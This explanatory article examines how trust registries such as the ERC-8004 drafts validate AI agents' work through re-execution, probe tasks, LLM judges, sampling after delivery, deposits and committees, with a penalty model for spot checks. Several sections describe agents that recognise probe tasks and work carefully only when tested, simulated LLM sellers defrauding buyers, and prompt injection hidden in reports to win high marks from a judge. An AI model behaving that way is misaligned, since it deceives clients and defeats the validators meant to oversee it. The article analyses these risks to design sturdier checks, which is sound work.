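# How Trust Registries Validate the Work of AI Agents: Re-execution, Spot Checks and LLM Judges

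## What a trust registry records and how agents' work can be checked

A trust registry is a shared record of AI agents' identities and past performance that anyone can consult before hiring one. An agent is a software system built on a large language model that carries out tasks for others, often with tools and a payment wallet. Agents that belong to different organisations may have no contract history or common platform by which to judge each other. A registry partly fills this gap with a public record of what each agent did and how it went. The first such design in wide use on blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep in common, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite them) is a draft standard called ERC-8004. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose data now run to 1 September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations under it on 16 blockchains. But *Can Trustless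 Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three of those chains up to May 2026 and found that most registrations were placeholders with no working agent behind them.

### From the look-up to the new entry

Suppose a small company has written a program that will hold customers' deposits and wants an outsider to check it for flaws before release. In the registry, it finds an unfamiliar agent that offers code audits. An identity file describes the agent and lists the addresses where it accepts requests. The registry also has ratings from earlier clients, each a score with a label for what it measures, such as uptime or success rate. It may also have results from validators, who are parties other than the agent and the client that have checked some of the agent's work. Larger files are stored off the blockchain. The blockchain itself holds scores, links and hashes, which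 are short file fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files.

The company likes what it reads and places an order. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paid work between agents, describes how the job could then run. The company creates the job in a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. It names the agent as provider, names an evaluator, sets a price and a deadline, and deposits the fee. The agent does the audit and submits a reference to its report, such as a hash. Only the evaluator can then accept the work, which sends the money to the agent, or reject it, which returns the money to the company. After the agent submits, the company can reclaim the fee on its own only if the deadline passes without a decision.

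The draft allows the client to be its own evaluator, but the company hired an auditor because it could not audit the code itself, so it appoints a validator. The validator examines the program, the brief and the report, and accepts the work. The outcome then goes into the registry. Crapis and colleagues recommend that a completed job count in the provider's favour and that a rejection count against it or not at all, depending on the reason. The next relying party (the person, agent or smart contract that reads the record to decide whether to trust the agent) sees this outcome as well as the entries the company saw.

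Until recently, the validation component of ERC-8004 was still a plan. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on a main network up to 13 May 2026, so relying parties were left with client ratings.

### Why client ratings fall short

An audit is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after paying for it. If the report lists no flaws, the program may be sound, or the agent may have skimmed it. The company will probably give the agent a high score either way, and may discover a missed flaw only when somebody uses it to steal the deposits.

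Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market of this kind with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four sellers competed for four buyers, in some versions over 16 rounds. Each buyer had a small or a serious problem with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. One treatment cost the seller 2 units and solved only the small problem, while another cost 6 and solved both. Sellers could therefore do too little, do too much, or deliver the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Fraud persisted unless the researchers gave the sellers explicit goals that included the buyers' welfare. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and so remember who had cheated them, had small and inconsistent effects on honesty.

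Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, so the experiment did not test a public registry. Unlike the company, the simulated buyers saw their payoff after every round, so they knew whether the treatment had solved the problem. In the one-round games, liability, a rule that forced sellers to solve the problem they had diagnosed, drew every buyer into the market. To enforce such a rule outside a simulation, someone has to establish whether the seller solved the problem, and client ratings cannot do that for an audit.

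Ratings can also be faked. The contracts of ERC-8004 reject scores from an agent's own controllers, but a controller can create new addresses, known as Sybil identities, and rate the agent from those. Posting a score costs a few cents, and *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top mark lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Even sincere ratings can mislead. An auditor that accepts only short, simple programs will earn excellent marks, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) identifies this weakness in any naive ledger of past performance. The paper also notes that a client can damage a competitor by ordering real work from it and falsely reporting that the work failed. Ratings can also miss some harm. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that if an agent leaks a client's private data, the client may have trouble tracing the leak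 to that agent.

### Re-execution, probe tasks and LLM judges

A validator needs a way to check the quality of the work without relying on the client's opinion. One way is re-execution, which means running the same task again with the same inputs and comparing the result with what the agent delivered. Suppose part of the company's order was to run a particular scanning tool over the program and list every warning. The validator runs the same version of the tool with the same settings and compares the two lists, which reveals any warning the agent left out. The draft *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) mentions this method, with validators "re-running the job", and has the agent supply a hash that covers everything a validator needs to do so, including the input and the output.

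Re-execution works only if the task is repeatable. The validator must have the same inputs and software, and must remove or control randomness. This is difficult with language models. An agent may have read web pages that have since changed, or called a model that its provider has since replaced. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the agent did the work honestly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites EigenAI as an attempt to solve this by making a model's output reproducible, so that others can re-run it and challenge it. A full re-run also takes about as much computation as the original job.

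In a probe task, the validator poses as a customer. It plants a flaw in a program and sends the program to the agent as an ordinary order. The agent fails if its report does not mention the flaw. Grading is easy because the validator already knows the right answer, but writing a realistic probe takes skill. The method also needs a disguise good enough that the agent treats the probe like any other paid work.

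Disguising the probes may be the harder part. Tomašev and colleagues list "vulnerability probing" as a threat to agents. A hostile client sends harmless-looking tasks to learn where an agent is weak. A validator's probe looks much the same to the agent. An agent trained, for good security reasons, to be wary of unusual requests from unknown clients may also learn to recognise probes.

Plenty of work gives different results when it is repeated and has no single right answer. A validator can check such work with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's output. The validator gives the judge the program, the brief, the audit report and a list of criteria, and the judge returns a score. The output must be gradable, meaning that a reader who did not do the work can assess its merits. A judge can check whether each reported flaw refers to a line of code that exists and whether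 the explanation makes sense. It is much less able to tell whether the report missed a flaw, because it would have to redo the audit to find out.

Tomašev and colleagues mention LLM-based checking only briefly, but two of their warnings apply to it. Subjective tasks can produce disagreement even under precise criteria. An agent can also attack the judge by hiding instructions in its report to award a high mark, a technique known as prompt injection.

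### Planted tests and sampled work

Checking every job is expensive, so a validator may settle for spot checks, which cover only some of the agent's tasks, chosen so that the agent cannot predict which. In a discussion of *ERC-8004* on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant suggested that validators save money and time by sampling outputs at random instead of re-running everything. Spot checks can take the form of probe tasks or post-delivery sampling. In post-delivery sampling, the validator picks real jobs to examine only after the agent has handed them in, and this difference in timing is important.

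A probe exists before the agent starts work, so the agent may be able to recognize it from the wording of the order, the newness of the client's wallet or a suspiciously tidy flaw. An agent that can tell probes from real orders can work carefully on the probes and carelessly on the rest, and its record will still look excellent. Post-delivery sampling gives the agent no such clue, because validators choose which jobs to examine only after the work is delivered. At most, the agent can know how often validators sample.

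This protection weakens if validators favour large jobs or certain clients, because the agent can learn the pattern. Selecting jobs after delivery also doesn't help if the agent can swap a careless report for a better one after learning that its job was selected. Submitting a hash of the report on delivery prevents this by fixing the report before anyone selects it.

A real job has no answer key, so a validator who samples the company's audit after delivery still has to re-run it, give it to an LLM judge or pay a human expert to check it. Probe tasks avoid this work, but the agent may recognize them as tests. An experiment in which a model spots planted tests is therefore strong evidence against probe tasks and much weaker evidence against sampling after delivery.

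### Deposits and votes

A bad verdict deters an agent only if the agent loses something as a result. Many designs use a stake, which is money that an agent or validator deposits and can lose for misconduct. A smart contract confiscates the deposit automatically, which is called slashing. Tomašev and colleagues propose a contract under which work is accepted by default. The agent deposits a stake before it starts. A dissatisfied client has a fixed period to object and must put up a matching deposit. If no automatic procedure can resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or slashes the money accordingly.

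The contract may not need a panel for computations that a machine can replay step by step. In a post in the *ERC-8004* discussion, the developers of the AgentChain project describe a procedure that lets any watcher dispute a result. The two sides narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller stretches of the calculation until one step remains. If each round divides the stretch into eight parts, 11 rounds are enough for 4 billion steps, because 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. Proof of the remaining step then decides who was wrong, and the loser forfeits its deposit. The developers are describing their own product, and the procedure assumes that two honest parties would get identical results. It could therefore settle a dispute about what a scanning tool printed, but not about whether an auditor's opinion was sound.

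Validation that rests on opinion calls for a committee, a group of validators whose combined votes give one validation result. The draft by De Rossi and colleagues allows for "k-of-n" committees. If k = 3 and n = 5, a verdict stands once three of the five members support it. A smart contract can reliably count these votes and move the money, but it doesn't check whether the members looked at the work. Gong similarly notes that a contract can enforce the conditions of an escrow but cannot by itself determine whether a data service delivered economically meaningful content.

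### Proof that a program ran

Two technologies can give stronger evidence than a vote about which program ran, though they can't show that its output was good. With trusted hardware (TEE attestation), a program runs in a protected area of a computer, which produces a signed statement identifying the program and, if the program records them, its input and output. A cryptographic proof of a model's computation (zkML) lets anyone confirm that the computation was correct without repeating it or seeing the model, although *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judges that this still requires too many resources for models with tens of billions of parameters.

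A user can have valid proof that a safety check ran even when the check is unreliable. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users verify that an agent's answer has passed through a particular guardrail, a filter that screens for unsafe or false content. To test the proof, they altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification detected every alteration. But one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught just 54% of the unsafe content in a test set, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Because the filter has to be public for the proof to work, a malicious developer could also study it and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

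Re-execution has the same limit. A match shows only that the stated procedure yields the stated output. A poor scanning tool, for example, will miss the same flaw on both runs. Judging whether the work is good requires either a known answer, as in a probe task, or a model or person with some competence in the subject.

The company might try to combine the two kinds of evidence. Probe tasks could show that a certain audit program finds flaws, and trusted hardware could show that the same program handled the company's order. But if the program contains a language model that recognises probes and makes an effort only on those, both findings could be true and the order could still be audited badly. A relying party would therefore first want to know whether the agents in a validation record can recognise a check, and whether they behave well only then. It would also want to know who chooses and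 pays the validators. In the version of ERC-8004 that Ethereum publishes, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, and an owner has an interest in choosing a lenient one. Finally, the relying party would want to know what prevents a validator and the agent it checks from agreeing on a favourable result and sharing the gains.

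## What the published specifications require of validation

ERC-8004 standardises how an agent's owner requests a check and how a validator records the answer, but it leaves the method of checking to the validator. Its Validation Registry is a smart contract with one function for opening a request, one for answering it and several for reading results. The examples of validators in the text that Ethereum publishes range from stakers who re-run the job to "trusted judges". Validators would therefore use the same function to record the result of a re-execution or an LLM judge's opinion.

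### Opening a request

The caller supplies the validator's address, the agent's number in the registry, a link to a file and a hash of that file. Only the agent's owner, or an operator the owner has authorized to manage the agent, may make the call. The file is stored off the blockchain. For the code audit in the earlier example, it would hold the program, the brief and the finished report.

The hash would expose any later change to the file, but it covers only what the owner chose to include, and nothing in the call ties the file to the company's order. A participant in the public discussion that De Rossi and colleagues opened on the Ethereum Magicians forum pointed out this gap and suggested a shared identifier for each piece of work. The participant also noted that the wording lets the owner omit the hash if the link already contains a fingerprint of the file, yet requires the validator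 to quote the hash in order to answer.

The file also has to stay online. In August 2025, De Rossi and colleagues listed incentives to guarantee this among possible future additions. If the owner takes the file down, the score and the hash remain on the blockchain, but nobody can repeat the check. Keeping the file public may be no better, because thieves could use an audit report that lists unrepaired flaws. The company would want to restrict access, and outsiders could then no longer check the validator's work.

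### Answering it

Only the validator whose address is named in the request can answer. The validator sends back the request's hash and a whole number from 0 to 100, and may add a link to a report, a hash of the report and a short label called a tag. The number can be used as a pass or fail (100 or 0) or can fall in between, but the standard doesn't define what the intermediate values mean.

A validator may answer the same request several times. According to the text Ethereum publishes, it might do this to post a provisional result first and a final one later. It doesn't have to explain why its answer changed. For each request, the contract stores the validator's address, the agent's number, the latest response, the tag and the time of the last update, so looking up a request returns only the latest response. Earlier responses remain in the event log, which people and ordinary software can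 search but smart contracts cannot read. If a validator posts 20 in the morning and 100 in the evening, an escrow contract that looks up the request that night would get 100, though a person could still find the 20 in the log.

Another function counts an agent's validations and returns their average. A relying party can restrict it to certain validators or to one tag. The text doesn't specify whether the average includes unanswered requests.

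### What changed after the first draft

The draft of August 2025 differed on several points that affect how far a relying party can trust the record.

| | August 2025 draft | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request a check | No rule stated | The agent's owner or operator |
| Who may validate | A registered agent, which may be a single party, a committee or a staked service | Any address that the request names |
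| Time limit | Requests lapse after "X seconds", with X left open | None |
| Where the result goes | Event log only | Event log and contract storage |
| Several answers to one request | Not mentioned | Allowed |

Dropping the time limit helps validators that use slow checking methods. AgentChain's procedure gives challengers 24 to 48 hours, and its developers asked in the thread begun by De Rossi and colleagues whether a validator could answer hours later. They took the last-update field as a sign that it could. But dropping the limit also makes a missing answer ambiguous, because a validator that finds bad work can spare the agent a zero by not answering, and the request will look the same as one the validator never opened.

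The rule on who may request a check matters more. The August wording arguably allowed a client or a validator to open a request, which the later wording rules out.

Both texts are drafts, and their wording could change again. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, described the specification as still a draft. In mid-2026 the developers of a proposed extension asked for comments from one member of the De Rossi team and from others "working on Validation Registry revisions".

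### What the owner can choose

The agent's owner chooses the validator, the job to be validated and when to request validation. Suppose an agent has completed 200 audits and was careless in 40 of them. Its owner knows or suspects which ones, and requests validation for ten of the others. Every validator is competent and honest, and the agent's average validation score is 100. A random sample of ten from the 200 audits would contain no careless ones only about one time in ten. The Validation Registry doesn't record how many jobs an agent has done, so a relying party cannot tell from it that the ten are a small, favorable selection.

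An owner can even name a validator that it controls. The text does not forbid this, and the August draft expressly let one agent fill several roles. An owner can also ask a validator for a private opinion first and open a public request only if the opinion is good. A relying party can protect itself against owner-controlled validators by counting only validators it already trusts, but this does not address private opinions or the owner's choice of jobs.

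The rule also makes both kinds of spot check awkward. A validator that sends an agent a probe task on its own initiative has no request to answer, so it cannot record the result as a validation. At most it could leave a client rating. Sampling after delivery could work if the owner opened a request for every job and the validator answered a random selection, but the owner would have to volunteer for this. Alternatively, the owner could make the validator an operator, which would let it open requests itself. This would give the validator a lot of power, since operators can also edit the agent's registration file.

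A forum participant proposed a separate registry for reporting incidents such as malicious behaviour. De Rossi and colleagues declined, saying that bad feedback and failed validations already cover failure. They were writing about the August draft, and their argument looks weaker under the later rule, where a failed validation can enter the record only if the owner asked for the check.

Results also stay with an agent's number when the agent changes, so old passes may be for software that no longer runs. The number is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an agent along with its record. An owner can also replace the language model behind the agent, as an AI developer pointed out in the same thread. The authors answered that the validator should design its check to verify the model when a particular model matters, and that users can rely on reputation in other cases.

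### A guide that contradicts the standard

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a public explorer for the standard, describes a system in which anybody can open a validation request. If that is right, the owner loses much of their control, because a rival or a worried client could name a strict validator and pick a suspicious job.

The specification contradicts this by using "MUST" for the owner-or-operator rule, which marks an absolute requirement in documents of this kind. The guide also describes a somewhat different interface, in which the person who opens the request sets the tag and a request number links the answer to the request. In the specification, the validator sets the tag and the hash links the answer to the request. Sample code in a companion guide from Quicknode (2026) includes a comment instructing developers to recheck the interface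 against the deployed contract. The explorer's page for one registered agent, Quicknode's *Validation Requester*, listed validations as "Coming Soon". Like the specification, the software development kit *erc8004 0.4.1* describes agents that request verification of their own work.

A registry that follows the standard can therefore be assumed to accept validation requests only from an agent's owner or operator. Particular deployments can be looser; on the network run by Nillion, for example, any party may request a validation.

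Quicknode's guide is more open than the standard about what can go wrong. A validator that takes bribes can give top scores without the contract detecting it, because the contract checks only that the response came from the right address. The guide recommends checking the validator's history and distrusting one that gives every agent 95 to 100. This test is less reliable when owners choose which jobs to submit, because if they submit only their best work, an honest validator will also give nearly every agent a very high score.

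### Can a contract act on a result?

The forum discussion opened with a complaint that the August draft recorded the validator's score only in the event log, which smart contracts cannot read. One participant called this "a big miss". If contracts could read results, validators could concentrate on checking, and other protocols could experiment with consequences such as slashing.

De Rossi and colleagues replied that nobody would decide whom to trust from a single validation. People would combine many entries and give more weight to reputable validators, which is hard to do on a blockchain. Storing less also keeps costs down. De Rossi's group then asked for cases where a single result would be useful.

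One participant gave escrow as an example. Alice wants to pay Bob for a job, but neither trusts the other. Alice deposits the fee, and a contract releases it once a third party they both accept has re-run the job and approved the result. A group vote or a hardware proof could work equally well in place of the re-run. In each case, the contract needs to read a single result, not an average.

A participant in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues had written an escrow that releases payment when a validator passes the work, and found a flaw in it. A validation request identifies the work only by a hash of the finished data. That data doesn't exist yet when Alice, the client, deposits her money, so the escrow can't specify her job. It can only require a passing result from a certain validator for Bob, whom she is hiring. Bob could do an easier job, have the validator pass that one, and collect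 Alice's fee. The participant proposed giving each task an identifier before work begins.

De Rossi and colleagues replied to the escrow proposal that they had designed the registry to log successful validations, with mechanisms such as escrow running elsewhere. Their co-author Davide Crapis had already written that letting contracts read results was probably worth the expense, and had suggested considering it for the next version. De Rossi and colleagues roughly estimated that adding labels for skill, task and context would double the cost of an entry on Ethereum from about 3 cents to 6, but said the estimate still needed checking.

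The later text addresses the critics' main objection by storing the response where contracts can read it. The flaw in the escrow remains because the text contains no task identifier. A validator could fix this by comparing the file with the original order before answering, but the registry doesn't require it. ERC-8183, the draft for paid work described earlier, avoids the problem by having the client name an evaluator for one specific job. A later draft on Ethereum's site takes a similar precaution for permissions given before an agent acts. The entry it passes to the Validation Registry includes a hash of the exact action the validator judged.

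The standard makes a validator's score readable but leaves incentives and slashing to each validation protocol. In the thread by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant asked for compulsory deposits. Another objected that a deposit gives too little security for most purposes without a way to settle disputes. This participant argued that payments, disputes, staking and reputation have to fit together, and that one fixed scheme would not suit every use. That is a reasonable defence of a minimal standard, but the record has no field for the validator's stake, so a 100 from a validator that could lose a large deposit looks the same as a 100 from one with nothing to lose. De Rossi and colleagues conceded that the trust model for staked validators needed more work. They also noted that such a validator may be a contract on the blockchain but still depends on a computer elsewhere to serve the files.

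### One number for different kinds of check

A second dispute was about aggregate reputation scores. One participant in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues called a single score "dangerous", arguing that putting too much into one metric favours monopolies. Another argued that trust depends on the task and on who is trusting whom, so Alice and Charlie can reasonably trust Bob to different degrees. But a participant pointed out that someone choosing an agent for new work needs some summary of its past, and suggested that several providers each publish their own.

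The authors had expected people to combine scores outside the blockchain, but the later text includes the averaging function, with its filters for validator and tag. The developers of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, reported in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues that the contract for their own version of the reputation component computes no average. It stores each score with a hash of the published rules behind it, so readers can limit a request to scores that follow rules they have examined.

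Averaging is a particular problem for validation because the checks differ so much in kind. In mid-2026, the operator of a validator that judges proposed trades explained in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues that a verdict of "caution" with a confidence of 0.78 would become a response of 78 in the registry. AgentChain's validator posts 100 if the agent wins a dispute over a computation and 0 if it loses. An agent with a 78 from the first validator and a 100 from the second would average 89, which is neither a level of confidence nor a rate of correct computations.

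The operator therefore asked for a fixed vocabulary of tags, so that readers could tell re-execution, hardware proofs, cryptographic proofs and judgement apart. It also argued that a different sanction suits each kind. Slashing can punish a wrong re-execution, but a single opinion can rarely be proved wrong, so a judge should sign its verdicts before the outcome is known and publish its mistakes. The operator's own public record then stood at six wins and six losses, which a relying party that saw only the 78 would not know.

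Another participant in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues wanted each entry to specify what was being claimed. Checking where an agent's input came from is different from proving which program ran, yet both can be recorded as a high score. The proposal was a hash that covers who authorised the action, which agent and program carried it out, the policy in force, the input and the output. The participants who took this up agreed that a judge should leave out the part about the program rather than set it to zero, which could suggest that the judge had tried to identify the program and failed.

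When several validators check the same work, a reader needs to know how their verdicts were combined to understand the final score. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, lets a network of validators act through the one address in a request, because somebody could bribe or compromise a lone validator. According to a forum participant who reviewed it, the network can require one pass, a majority or unanimity. If three validators err independently and each wrongly passes bad work 10% of the time, bad work gets through 27.1% of the time when one pass is enough, 2.8% when two are needed and 0.1% when all three must agree. Requiring unanimity will also reject more good work.

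A separate draft on Ethereum's site does prescribe what to check, defining verification for tokens, media content, smart-contract code, web applications and wallets. But only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results, which include a combined risk score from 0 to 100. Outsiders would have to rely on any attestations that verification providers post to the Validation Registry.

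### Recording how strong a check was

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a record that shows how checks differ. The entry for each check lists the agent, the task, the procedure and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. Static analysis, in which a tool reads code without running it, ranks below automated tests in strength, and automated tests rank below a hostile review by an expert. The framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each field of work, on which recent and strong checks count for more.

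Their example shows how an average score can hide an agent's record on a particular kind of task. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks, with 92% success under automated tests. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success under expert review. A client now needs an audit of a financial program that holds $10 million. A single score favours α, because β's success rate across all its work is about 87%. The audit cards favour β, even if α has passed ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The client could turn α away or ask it for a larger deposit.

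A relying party could partly do this with ERC-8004 by filtering on a tag such as "security audit" and on validators known to use experts. It would have to learn each validator's methods from another source, because ERC-8004 provides only one free-form tag for both the field and the type of check.

Chishti and colleagues' framework also has the task owner (the client), rather than the agent, specify how validators should check the work. In the $10 million example, the client demands expert review before any agent gets the job. The agent therefore can't choose a lenient test after seeing how the work turned out, though the client still has to know what a good test looks like.

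The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. The hardest problem is that the system needs weights to combine checks of different strength, and a ranking doesn't provide those weights. For example, knowing that an expert review is stronger than a scanner doesn't establish whether it is stronger than ten scanners. The paper lists how to measure strength as an open question and suggests starting with how well each procedure holds up when agents face it repeatedly and learn to pass it. There is also no agreed machine-readable way to describe a procedure.

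Most of this could run without a blockchain, since the framework separates the rules for reputation from the storage. The framework still calls for one because the operator of an ordinary database could selectively delete entries, even if every entry were signed. A participant in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues pointed to RFC 7071, an existing internet standard for exchanging reputation data without a blockchain. It gives systems a common way to express a rating but doesn't prescribe how to check the work behind it.

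Better labels also depend on honest validators. Chishti and colleagues warn that an agent and a validator can collude on false approvals, and a corrupt expert could submit one under the highest rank. For high-stakes work, they recommend assigning validators at random and having several check the same work independently. ERC-8004 lets a validation network do this behind its address, but the agent's owner decides which network to name and which jobs to send it.

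## The theory of spot checks and penalties

Even a validator that can choose which jobs to check lacks the resources to check them all, so it has to rely on the threat of a check to keep the agent careful on the rest. Whether the threat works depends mainly on how often the validator checks and how much the agent stands to lose.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the code auditor from the earlier example charges $100 per audit. A careful audit costs it $40 in computing and a careless one $10, so it makes $60 from honest work and $90 from careless work that nobody notices. The $30 difference is g, its gain from cheating once. Let p be the probability that a validator checks the job, and let S be the agent's loss, relative to honest work, if a check exposes the cheating.

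A careless audit escapes the check with probability 1 − p and gains the agent g. With probability p, the validator finds it out and the agent loses S. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pS, which is negative once

S > g(1 − p)/p

At p = 5%, the penalty must exceed 19g, or $570. Rejection alone leaves the agent $70 worse off than honest work would have, because it gets no fee and has still spent $10. A deposit of a little over $500 would have to cover the rest. Checking one job in five would lower the required penalty to 4g, and checking one in a hundred would raise it to 99g.

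If the validator checks one job in 20, an agent that cheats on every job gets away with 19 cheats on average before a check exposes it. The penalty must be at least as large as the total gain from those 19 cheats.

Individual agents can be much luckier than average. An agent that cheats 20 times escapes every time with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After 60 cheats, the probability is below 5%. An auditor that was careless on 20 of its 200 jobs could therefore easily have a spotless record. The threat of a check can still deter such agents, because it only has to make cheating unprofitable on average. Deterrence on average is not enough for a relying party, which has to judge one particular agent from its record.

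The formula also assumes that checks are never wrong. If a check exposes a careless job only half the time, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the required penalty rises to 39g. If the same check also fails one careful job in ten, honest agents also risk the penalty, and S has to rise to about 49g to keep honesty the better choice. An agent that never cheats would then lose an average of about a quarter of g per job to wrongful penalties.

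All of this assumes that somebody weighs the gain against the loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model does. Its owner has good reason to weigh them, because the owner puts up the deposit and decides how much computing to pay for.

### Sabotage in volunteer computing

Computer scientists studied spot checks long before AI agents existed, for projects that run on volunteers' idle computers. SETI@home, for example, used hundreds of thousands of volunteers' computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (Sarmenta, 2001) addresses the problem that some volunteers may send back false results. The traditional defence was to give each piece of work to several volunteers and wait for matching answers, which at least doubles the work.

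Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a method that needs less computation. A volunteer computing project checks a random share of the results. When it finds a false one, it throws out everything that volunteer has sent, has the work redone and, if possible, bans the volunteer. Checking at a rate of 10% adds about 11% to the total work.

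Let b be the share of saboteurs among the volunteers and n the number of pieces each volunteer handles. With a ban in force, Sarmenta puts the share of false results that survive at no more than roughly

b/(1 − b) × 1/(pne)

where e is about 2.718. If 20% of volunteers are saboteurs, each handles 50 pieces and p is 10%, at most about 1.8% of the accepted results are false. Without checks, the figure could be 20%. The most damaging saboteur in this example sends about ten false results among its 50, because the project would usually catch a greedier one before the end.

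This result depends on the ban. If a saboteur can do l pieces of work, leave and rejoin under a new name, the bound becomes b/(pl). With l = 10, the bound is back at 20%, so the checks no longer guarantee any benefit.

Sarmenta's saboteurs want to spoil the calculation and have no fee or deposit to lose, so the project can punish them only with a ban, but it can discard their earlier work. Discarding earlier work is harder for a registry, because a client may have released the audited program months before a check exposes the auditor.

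*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) deals with participants who are paid for computing and so have a reason to claim credit for work they skipped. For example, a project might search for the input that produces a given output from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Each participant searches a different range of inputs, and only one range contains the answer, so someone who reports "nothing found" without searching will nearly always be right.

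Golle and Mironov's solution was to plant results that the project already knew. The project secretly picks a few inputs from each range, computes their outputs and adds these to the list of targets. A participant who searches the whole range will find all the planted inputs. If there are five, a participant who searches only half the range will find them all about 3% of the time. The project can vary the number of planted inputs so participants don't know when they have found the last one.

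A participant can't tell the planted targets from the real one, because all outputs of such a function look equally random. Tests are harder to hide in most other tasks. Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, pointed out that existing methods relied on test jobs that participants could never recognise, and that generating such jobs was "still an open problem". They therefore revised the theory to allow for participants who may recognise some test jobs. This revision also matters for AI agents, because an order for a code audit contains far more clues that it is a test than a random-looking number does.

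### When the agent recognises probes

Now suppose the checks are probe tasks, which make up a share p of the agent's jobs. The agent flags a share t of the probes as tests and mistakenly flags a share f of ordinary jobs. It works carefully on every job it flags and cheats on the rest.

Of all the agent's jobs, p(1 − t) are probes it has failed to recognise, and (1 − p)(1 − f) are ordinary jobs it has correctly taken for ordinary. The chance that a job it cheats on is a probe is therefore

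p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 5%, t = 90% and f = 10%, this comes to 0.005/0.86, or about 0.58%. Putting that rate into the original inequality gives a required penalty of 171g, which for the auditor is $5,130 instead of $570. These recognition rates are illustrative, not measured.

The same result can be written more simply:

S > g × (1 − p)/p × (1 − f)/(1 − t)

The last factor accounts for the agent recognising probes. In the example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the original 19g to 171g. An agent that flags jobs at random has t = f, so the factor is 1 and the result is still 19g. The table keeps p at 5% and f at 10% and varies the share of probes the agent recognises.

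| Probes the agent flags | Chance that a cheat falls on a probe | Penalty must exceed | Chance that 20 cheats all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 19g | 36% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 34g | 56% |
| 90% | 0.58% | 171g | 89% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 1,710g | 99% |

An agent that can recognize probes is a problem even if it often mistakes ordinary jobs for them. One that flags 99% of probes and 60% of ordinary jobs would still cheat on the other 40% of ordinary jobs, and the penalty would have to exceed 760g to stop it. Its caution means it misses some opportunities to cheat, but it runs very little risk on the ones it takes.

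A validator can respond by sending more probes. If an agent recognises 90% of them, about 32% of its jobs would have to be probes to bring the required penalty back to 19g, and the validator would pay the full fee for each. Better disguises may be cheaper. Cutting recognition from 90% to 50% lowers the required penalty from 171g to 34g. Reaching 34g by sending more probes instead would take about four times as many.

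### Sampling after delivery

The agent's ability to recognize checks stops mattering when the validator picks orders at random after the agent has delivered them. The agent may still take more care over orders it finds suspicious, but they are just as likely to be picked as the others. In the formula, t equals f, so the penalty again only has to exceed 19g, as long as the agent can't change its work after the orders are picked.

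Without an answer key, a validator that samples jobs after delivery will miss some careless work, but this method may still deter carelessness better than probes. Suppose the validator checks 5% of jobs under either method and grades probes perfectly, but the agent recognises 90% of the probes. Ignoring false accusations, sampling after delivery deters better as long as the validator catches at least 12% of the careless jobs it checks. A fairly weak LLM judge might manage that on some kinds of work, but perhaps not on audits that miss a flaw, so the validator may still need probes for those.

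Some other jobs require probes. A new agent has no delivered work to sample, and a client may refuse to show its program to a validator. Some dangers are also too rare to wait for, such as an order that tempts the agent to steal, so a validator has to create the situation to see how the agent behaves. If an agent moves money or deletes files, a check after delivery comes too late to prevent damage, whereas a well-designed probe puts no client at risk.

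When answers can be compared, a validator can also use ordinary work as the test, so there are no special test jobs for a saboteur to recognise. Sarmenta simulated a system that gave the same piece of work to several volunteers and counted disagreement with the accepted answer as a failed check. With 20% saboteurs and no bans, the system kept the average error rate below one in a million while doing a little over 2.5 times the original work. But the method requires honest workers to give answers in identical form, so it can't be used for most audits.

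In the thread by De Rossi and colleagues, a respondent called the suggestion of random sampling "fully compatible with current design" and predicted that researchers would find more efficient versions, probably different ones for different types of task. The respondent hoped to see two methods improved, one of which was Proof of Sampling. The reply predates the rule that only an agent's owner or operator can request a check.

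### Proof of Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024), who work at the company Hyperbolic Labs, turned post-delivery sampling into a complete protocol for networks in which strangers run AI models for a fee. The protocol targets servers that charge for a large model, such as Llama2-70B, but secretly run the smaller Llama2-13B.

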